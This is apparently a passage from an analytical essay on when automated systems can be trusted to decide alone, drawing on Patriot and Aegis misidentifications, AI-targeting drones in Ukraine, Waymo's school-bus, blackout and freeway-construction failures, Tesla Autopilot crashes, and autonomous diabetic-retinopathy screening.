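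Other accounts differ on what Patriot misclassified. The Defense Science Board writes that the system classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation traced the incident to operators at two Patriot batteries. The disagreement may never be resolved, because Riggs's sources said none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Hawley's account is that the second look failed because it depended on an officer remembering, in a few seconds, what an ordinary-sounding order would do in that mode.

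A second battery, about 100 miles to the south, handled a similar case correctly. White had been flying with another F/A-18, and Riggs's sources said it also suddenly appeared on the screen as a ballistic missile. This crew was further from the supposed threat and had more time. Despite orders to launch, its officers waited to examine the flight data and didn't fire. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot White down. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its crew no longer trusted the system and held fire. The sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

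If these accounts are accurate, people could sometimes catch Patriot's mistakes when they had time and a reason for doubt, but this is weak evidence that they would do so reliably. A crew that distrusted the system might also have held its fire against a real missile.

### Did trust built on missiles carry over to aircraft?

Even a very accurate system would have struggled to avoid false alarms in Iraq, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles Patriot engaged. If Patriot had recognized every missile and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the missiles it reported would have been friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were against friendly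 aircraft. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 batteries monitoring the sky, there could have been millions of chances for a mistake. The Army could learn almost nothing from Patriot's success against missiles about how often it would mistake something else for one.

Hawley thinks that the Army trusted Patriot too much because of the 1991 Gulf War, and that crews in 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board partly supports this view. It found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that its largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

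But both crews thought they were dealing with missiles. As far as anyone knows, neither decided that a machine good at stopping missiles could also be trusted with jets, so this wasn't trust transfer in the ordinary sense. In effect, the Army already had a version of staging by ambiguity in 2003, since Patriot had automatic fire for missiles and no assigned role against aircraft. It failed because the machine classified the targets, and a crew can't give ambiguous cases extra scrutiny if the machine presents them as clear.

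Other explanations don't depend on trust in the system. The Tornado had a faulty transponder, the battery lacked its radios, and the crew had a minute to decide. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the system. He puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software, with feedback from soldiers coming too late to change the basic design. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or included it in the training. According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and the Army hadn't warned Patriot units in Kuwait.

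These explanations are compatible with Hawley's, since an institution that thinks its system works is less likely to spend money on fixing a known fault. His account is weaker because nobody measured how much the crews trusted Patriot, or whether they would have trusted it less without the 1991 record. He had also been warning about this for a decade, so he was not a neutral observer. There is fairly good evidence that the Army as an institution carried its confidence from one setting into another, but much less about what individual operators were thinking, which researchers can test more directly in experiments.

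After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. That protected aircraft, but it took away Patriot's autonomy on clear targets as well as ambiguous ones. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop.

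The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley agrees that operators should question the system, but he doubts that people can supervise such a machine well for long. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley still favors a high level of automation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators.

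### The airliner that people misread

Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. On July 3, 1988, the ship was in the Strait of Hormuz, looking into reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships, when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. Within about four minutes, the crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire.

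The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would. The crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. Hildreth notes that the officers remembered a descent, but the ship's recordings later proved them wrong. One operator pressed the wrong button 23 times, then reported that he had pressed the right one a few times. People's accounts of their own decisions can be as misleading as Patriot's "probable kill."

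Investigators at the time put much of the blame on "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress fit the evidence to the attack they expect. Later researchers thought information overload and poor displays were more likely causes. Ding writes that the screen showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

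Aegis may also have misled the crew by changing the airliner's track number. According to one reconstruction, it did this automatically, without alerting them, and gave the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data showing a descent, but for the wrong plane.

The Vincennes disaster shows that an ambiguous case does not become safe just because a person decides it. Whether the ship's computer should have decided instead is unclear, because nobody has shown what it would have done, and a correct altitude is only one clue. A rule that treated descending aircraft as hostile would have spared the airliner in 1988 but would still have led to the Tornado being shot down in 2003. A single disaster also doesn't give an error rate for people, because there is no count of how often crews in the Gulf correctly identified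 an airliner.

The US Navy repeated the mistake of 2003 in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning from a mission over Yemen for an incoming missile and shot it down (The Washington Times, 2025). The ship narrowly missed a second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found a rapid series of missteps, along with rushed training and failed equipment. Because the causes were so mixed, it would be hard to use the incident to argue for giving either people or machines more of the decision.

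### Drones that choose their targets

Patriot and Aegis were built to defend against air attack. In Ukraine, both sides have been experimenting with drones that pick out targets on the ground, and much less is known about how well these drones work.

The earliest reported deaths came in 2024 near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that ten Ukrainian drones, using AI to identify targets, attacked a field there and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

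That statement is more about a place than about recognizing anyone. If a commander is sure that only enemy soldiers are in a field, he has done most of the classifying by choosing the field, and the drones only have to find people. They would still need to notice a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. The reported result gives the number of dead but not whom the drones should have spared, so we can't judge their accuracy from it. A drone maker also has an interest in making the weapon sound effective.

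On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been operating autonomously. According to Meduza's summary of that report, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators think an operator programs such drones to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. They think that as the drone approaches, it chooses the final target by itself, because it has been trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks.

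A propane tank has a distinctive shape and isn't camouflaged, so it is probably easy for a vision system to recognize. But it isn't military by nature, so recognizing it correctly doesn't settle whether an army may attack it. A drone could identify propane tanks perfectly and still carry out many illegal attacks. In that case, targets that are easy to recognize would make the drone more dangerous, because it would find them more reliably.

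The drone doesn't seem to have reached the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there. Bad flying may therefore have been the immediate cause of the deaths, and the incident is weak evidence of how well the drone could recognize a tank. A person had also chosen the gas station, so under Directive 3000.09 it would be arguable whether the operator or the drone had selected the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the operators "selected a target category, not a victim," which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths.

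This whole account relies on Ukrainian forensic work reported by the Times, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Inside, they found small Nvidia computers with unencrypted images of the terrain, and code that indicated which kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, and the code is better evidence that it could choose its target. But the wreckage the Times photographed came from two other drones in the attack, and outsiders would have to examine the fatal drone and its software to confirm the account.

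Ukraine is running its own tests of AI target selection in Crimea, where nobody has reported any deaths so far. Neither army has released a count of the targets its drones correctly left alone, the figure that would matter most for civilians.

### The school in Minab

In early 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign in Iran, a deadly strike on a school in the city of Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. No inquiry seems to have publicly established what part AI played in the strike, if any, so there is no sound basis for blaming AI or clearing it of responsibility.

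The difference would matter a great deal for staging autonomy. If people wrongly listed the school as a military building and AI played no part, the Minab strike would be like the Vincennes, a human error on a case that should have been clearer. If software proposed the school and an officer approved it without time to check, the strike would be closer to the Tornado, where a crew acted on a machine's classification they had little way to question.

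In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions involving AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hawley had seen the same problem with Patriot. The rules required "positive human control," but in his experience officials were satisfied with a "warm body" at the control station. An inquiry into Minab would therefore need to find out not only whether any software suggested the target, but also what the person who approved the strike could see and how long they had to look at it.

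## Do driverless cars' operating limits separate easy driving from hard?

Armies seldom publish the exact conditions in which their weapons may fire without approval, but driverless-car companies have to be more open. In California, for example, a company that wants a permit must tell the state which roads, weather and speeds its cars can handle. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. A company that starts in sunny suburbs and adds dense cities later seems to be giving its cars autonomy first where decisions are unambiguous, but this is true only if the hard cases stay outside the ODD.

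### What the limits cover

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the standard's 2018 definition, which says an ODD is the operating conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function." A company can restrict the weather, the area or the time of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent. In one example from Standardland's *ODD*, a vehicle drives only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. In another, a system works only on freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

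J3016 also sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. The descriptions below of the three relevant levels follow SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the latest revision.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises continually and steps in when needed |
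| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an obvious malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Doesn't need to drive to reduce risk |

Robotaxis are Level 4, so nobody in the car has to take over when conditions change. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, explains that a Level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself, but this isn't guaranteed, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 car must always handle such situations by itself.

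The car has to reach a "minimal risk condition." The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) defines this, after J3016, as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. This is the driving version of abstention, but abstaining is harder for a car than for software that reads X-rays, because an X-ray can wait in a queue while a car on a freeway has to stop somewhere. Stanford CIS (2022), the university's Center for Internet and Society, listed possible stopping places ranging from an active traffic lane to a wide shoulder, a parking lot or the front of an emergency department.

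The car must first detect that it is leaving its ODD, which guidance from the University of York treats as a separate requirement from driving safely inside the limits. Some conditions are simple to check. A map shows whether the car is in its permitted area, a clock shows whether it is daytime, and the company can check the forecast before it sends the car out. CEDR, an association of European road authorities, describes how advance information about roadworks, bad weather, traffic jams and tunnels would let a car assess them before it reaches them.

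But a car that hasn't been alerted to roadworks in advance has to recognize them from cones and signs. Checking the condition "not under construction" is then itself a classification problem, and a car that fails to recognize the site will keep driving outside its limits.

The larger difficulty is that an operational design domain (ODD) describes the setting, while the ambiguity usually comes from what happens there. Even on a dry, familiar street at noon, a police officer may wave the car through a red light, or a pedestrian may step off the curb and hesitate.

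### Two older failures on ordinary streets

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the car was on an established test route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

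The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, because of concerns about false alarms.

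A test driver was supposed to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management.

Uber's software had trouble classifying Herzberg, but the car didn't need to know what she was. It should have braked for a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object in its path. Ambiguity about a category matters only if the possible categories call for different actions, and it mattered here because the software's predictions depended so heavily on the label. Uber could have kept this car off the road by ruling out driving at night, but it couldn't have ruled out a woman pushing a bicycle by listing permitted roads and weather.

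On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but with someone under the car, the only safe action was to stay put. The car was carrying out a version of its fallback, which caused much of the harm. Moving to a safe state when in doubt still depends on the software recognizing what has just happened.

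California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, partly because officials thought the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Both systems are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's cars, but the crashes are still useful because they happened in ordinary conditions.

### From the Phoenix suburbs to the freeway

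Alphabet's Waymo has expanded furthest. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 in suburbs of Phoenix, where streets are wide and rain is rare. It later expanded to San Francisco, which has hills, fog, cyclists and double-parked trucks. California's utilities commission approved commercial service there in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

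The steps so far look like a move from easy driving to hard, but the last step, onto freeways, does not. A freeway has no crosswalks, hardly any pedestrians or cyclists, and traffic that all goes the same way. By Ramos's standard for weapons, it is a far more structured setting than a city street. Yet Waymo didn't open freeways to the public until November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that a year later they were available in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

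Speed is probably the main reason Waymo took on city streets before freeways. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, because energy rises with the square of speed. It also covers 95 feet every second, so its software has to identify obstacles from much further away. A robotaxi that is unsure what to do can stop on a side street and only delay a few people, but if it stops in a freeway lane, a truck may hit it from behind. Freeways present fewer ambiguous cases than city streets, but each one leaves less time to respond and can do more harm. Waymo's order therefore makes much more sense as a way to limit the harm from errors than as a ranking by ambiguity.

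Waymo doesn't rely on the order alone. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. How a company or regulator should decide that a car is ready for the next step is a separate question.

### How safe are the cars inside their limits?

Waymo's driverless cars are very safe on the usual measure, which compares their crashes with those of human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The advantage seems to be even larger for serious crashes, for which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a company figure of 95 percent fewer.

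Waymo's researchers set out their method in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with police records of human crashes in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where the cars drove most. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, which is reasonable but depends on an estimate. The study left out freeways. Waymo did the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of the data because federal rules require the company to report crashes to the government.

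The 82 percent figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and most of those miles were surely routine. How much it can show about rare situations is a statistical question, but a simpler limit is that it measures only injury crashes, which are one kind of failure. A car that passes a stopped school bus, blocks an ambulance or drives through a closed construction lane still adds safe miles to the total if no one is hurt, so Waymo's best-known failures of the past year would hardly change the figure.

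In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, so a comparison with human crash rates is most useful for events like this.

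### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Competent judges would agree about nearly every such case. Waymo's cars usually recognized the bus, but in the fall of 2025 they began stopping and then driving on while children were still getting on or off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of its way.

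Both instructions were sensible, and a person would see no conflict between them, because a bus stays put while it loads children. The case was clear to people but hard for the machine. The system could already avoid blocking buses, and it had handled this situation better before an update introduced the bad behavior. A good record with one version of the software therefore didn't guarantee a good record with the next.

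NHTSA began asking questions after a Waymo car came out of a side street and turned left around the front of a stopped school bus, passing close to students who were getting off. Waymo sent a correction to its cars between November 5 and 17 and formally recalled 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, over about seven weeks, and no collisions. The relevant failure rate is per stopped school bus, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many buses the cars waited for correctly. The rate per mile is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, based on NHTSA's figure of roughly two million miles a week for the fleet, but nearly all those miles were driven with no stopped school bus present.

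The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car with nobody in it that came to a bus loading students in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

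The car stopped and referred the case to a person, as a supporter of staging would want, but the person got it wrong, and the car would have done better to keep waiting. The general version of Chow's rule implies that referring a case helps only if the person is less likely than the car to make a mistake. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the worker answered as they did. They may have had a poor view or too little time, or have taken the other drivers' behavior as evidence that the signals were off.

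In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished the update. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one violation, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That suggests later changes helped, although summer vacation covered part of that period and police don't cite every violation.

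An ODD could have helped in Austin, but only by excluding a lot of easy driving. School buses run on a timetable, and the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at those hours until the problem was solved, but Waymo refused. The restriction would have prevented most encounters with school buses, but also thousands of ordinary rides at the busiest time of day.

### A third of the city's traffic lights

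On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and drivers were supposed to treat each affected intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo had prepared its cars for this. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm its software's reading of the situation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these workers give advice when the software is uncertain how to proceed, but don't take control of the car. With so many traffic lights out at once, requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

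According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a public hearing on the December power outage, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The 1,500 figure may count some cars more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car could stop several times.

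A calculation shows how a reasonable precaution can fail so badly. If a company has 40 remote workers who can each answer two requests a minute, together they can answer 80. On a normal day, ten requests come in every minute and nobody waits. In a blackout, 100 come in every minute, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. This calculation leaves out the cars stuck behind them, some of which will also request help.

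Chow's rule assumes that each referral does the same harm however many cases arrive. In San Francisco, each request delayed the others and made them more harmful. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure." According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

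It is hard to say whether the blackout was inside Waymo's ODD. One dark traffic light certainly was, since the cars had instructions for it. When a third of the city's lights went dark together, each car was in the same situation as with one dark light, but the problem for the fleet was very different. An ODD written for a single vehicle doesn't include the number of people available to respond to requests for help. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

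Mexico Business News reports that San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and blocking traffic in the months before the August 2023 approval. Despite these warnings, neither the company nor the regulators planned for a thousand stalled cars, perhaps because a single one is only a nuisance.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller. It has since given the cars more information about power outages so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively." This raises coverage by letting the cars settle more cases without help. The change is probably right, because 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars can do it. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published how many of those crossings a person confirmed first.

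### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars next had trouble with freeway construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times in April 2026, and in May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo blamed software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second fault resembles the one with the school buses, because in both cases a sensible instruction overrode a more important one.

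The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have put them on the cars' maps. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and improved how it tracked planned closures. It began resuming freeway trips on June 25.

Rivers reports eight further incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes three cars entering an active construction closure on Route 101 on November 5. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were driving across the lanes to slow traffic, and it briefly used the shoulder.

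On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called them an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already halted its California freeway trips once that year. Waymo also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over the incursions. As of November 30, it had no permanent fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

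Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and other vehicles must also have entered closed lanes that fall. The incident counts, 13 in the spring and 11 in the fall, don't show whether the June update worked, because the number of freeway miles may have changed a lot in between. The regulator still had good reason not to wait for an injury, because people on foot were working in those lanes and the company had already tried once to correct the problem.

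A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A person who briefly loses sight of an officer usually assumes the last instruction still applies. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this on November 6.

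These incidents suggest that freeways combine long stretches of very easy driving with an occasional hard case. A limit that treats the whole road as one condition has to allow both or exclude both. Waymo at first allowed freeway driving, and California then banned it. The ban prevents the incursions, but it also rules out every uneventful freeway trip and may move those trips to slower streets with more pedestrians.

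Operating limits work better for hazards that outside conditions help predict, such as flooding, than for those they don't, such as a police officer stepping into the road. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Judging the depth of water from its surface is hard for people too. Instead of waiting for a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A forecast of heavy rain is only a rough guide to where the water will be, but it is available before the car sets out.

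### Drivers who go beyond the limits

A company that runs its own fleet can enforce the system's operating limits. In a customer's own car, the driver may decide where to use the system. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla intended the steering function for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but for years drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

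In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the system, and that Tesla's design let him use it on a road it wasn't meant for. It recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to keep such systems within their intended conditions. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in much the same way on a highway with cross traffic in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla argued that operational design domain (ODD) limits don't suit a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use it.

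That would be a fair division of labor if drivers knew where the system stopped being reliable and kept watching. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation after reviewing 956 crashes. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have contributed, and a serious gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the warnings were enough, partly because some updated cars had crashed.

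This may partly be trust transfer, since some drivers probably saw Autopilot handle a hundred miles of open highway and then trusted it at an intersection. But investigators who start from crashes don't see the drivers who used the system carefully, and can't easily separate trust from distraction or from the impression that the name "Autopilot" gives. Boredom after a long drive is another common explanation, but it doesn't fit the Delray Beach crash, because the driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact.

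## Which medical decisions have regulators let AI make alone?

Medical devices have operating limits too, and these can be much tighter than a robotaxi's. A company that wants to sell a device must state its intended use, which covers what the device is for, which patients it suits, who operates it and what they do with the result. The regulator reviews evidence for that use, and the company may market the device only for that purpose. An intended use can also limit what the device has to determine, while a driving system's limits describe only the setting. For example, software intended only to detect more than mild retinal damage in adults with diabetes doesn't have to identify other eye problems.

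Even a narrow question has hard cases, because some patients' retinal disease is close to the line between mild and more than mild. But a regulator can measure in advance how often the software gets the answer wrong, which is much harder to do for city driving.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI medical devices it has authorized. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries as of September 4, 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. There were 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, and none of the listed devices uses generative AI.

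Nearly all of these devices only assist clinicians, for example by outlining a possible tumor or moving an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's list. The FDA's list gives each device's name, maker and specialty, but not whether someone has to check its output, so it can't be used to count the devices that act alone. The best-known devices that do are IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, which all screen for diabetic retinopathy.

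### One question about diabetes

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff's company, IDx, built IDx-DR so that staff at an ordinary doctor's office could do the screening.

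A staff member takes two photographs of each retina. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough and, if they aren't, prompts the staff member to retake them. A second checks for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny hemorrhages, and combines them into a single result without a doctor having to look at the photographs. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the office refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should come back for another screening in a year. If the pictures are still too poor after several attempts, the software gives no result.

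In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had allowed in any field of medicine, for adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The decision rested largely on a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. For the 819 participants who could be fully analyzed, Abràmoff and colleagues compared the software's answers with those of an expert center that had better photographs and three-dimensional retinal scans.

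| IDx-DR's answer | Patients with more than mild retinopathy | Patients with mild retinopathy or none |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the software caught 87.2 percent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand, which were 85 and 82.5 percent.

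The software caught 87 percent of cases with nobody checking its answers. Nearly all the patients it missed had moderate retinopathy, which is near the cutoff. The professional guideline recommends checking such patients more often than once a year, so a wrong answer could delay their care. Of the 38 patients whose photographs showed retinopathy that threatened their sight, the software flagged 37, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues note that in earlier studies using the same standard, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught only 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the software was replacing either a fallible exam or, more often, no exam.

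An almost identical version had scored 97 percent in a laboratory test, where experts judged the same photographs as the software. The score was lower in the trial partly because the experts there could see more of the retina, and in depth, so they could notice what the photographs left out.

The expert center graded 852 patients, and IDx-DR produced a result for 819 of them (96.1 percent). It rejected the other 33 because of poor image quality, and 10 of those had more than mild retinopathy. This proportion is slightly higher than among the rest, so a rejection is safe only if somebody else examines the patient. Another 40 patients had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been about 81 percent.

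A less obvious drawback of the narrow question is that patients may read too much into a negative result. Eleven patients had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and the software didn't flag six of them. This wasn't an error under the software's intended use, which doesn't include detecting glaucoma. But a patient who hears that the eye test was negative could easily skip an appointment with a specialist who would have checked for other diseases too.

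*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics using the system. It also notes that the manufacturer accepts legal liability for the software's answers, which the review calls exceptional.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Rejecting poor photographs kept IDx-DR's trial results good and affected only one patient in 26. Rejections were a bigger problem for Google's retinopathy software. Between late 2018 and mid-2019, Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs and the software returned a result within minutes. In the first six months, it rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images.

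Nurses often worked in rooms they couldn't fully darken, and some had very little time for each patient. Rejected images frustrated them, particularly when they could see that the retina looked healthy despite a slight blur. A rejection meant sending the patient to a specialist, sometimes at a hospital that was hard to reach, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

The two rejection rates aren't strictly comparable. Google's figure counts images, while the IDx-DR trial counted patients after up to five retries, and about a quarter of them needed eye drops to widen their pupils. The Thai study is also old, and Google has since improved the system. But the study still shows a risk of letting software abstain from ambiguous cases. The software had learned from good photographs, so it treated many pictures that a nurse found clear as ambiguous, and patients had to spend a day travelling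 as a result.

### Normal chest X-rays

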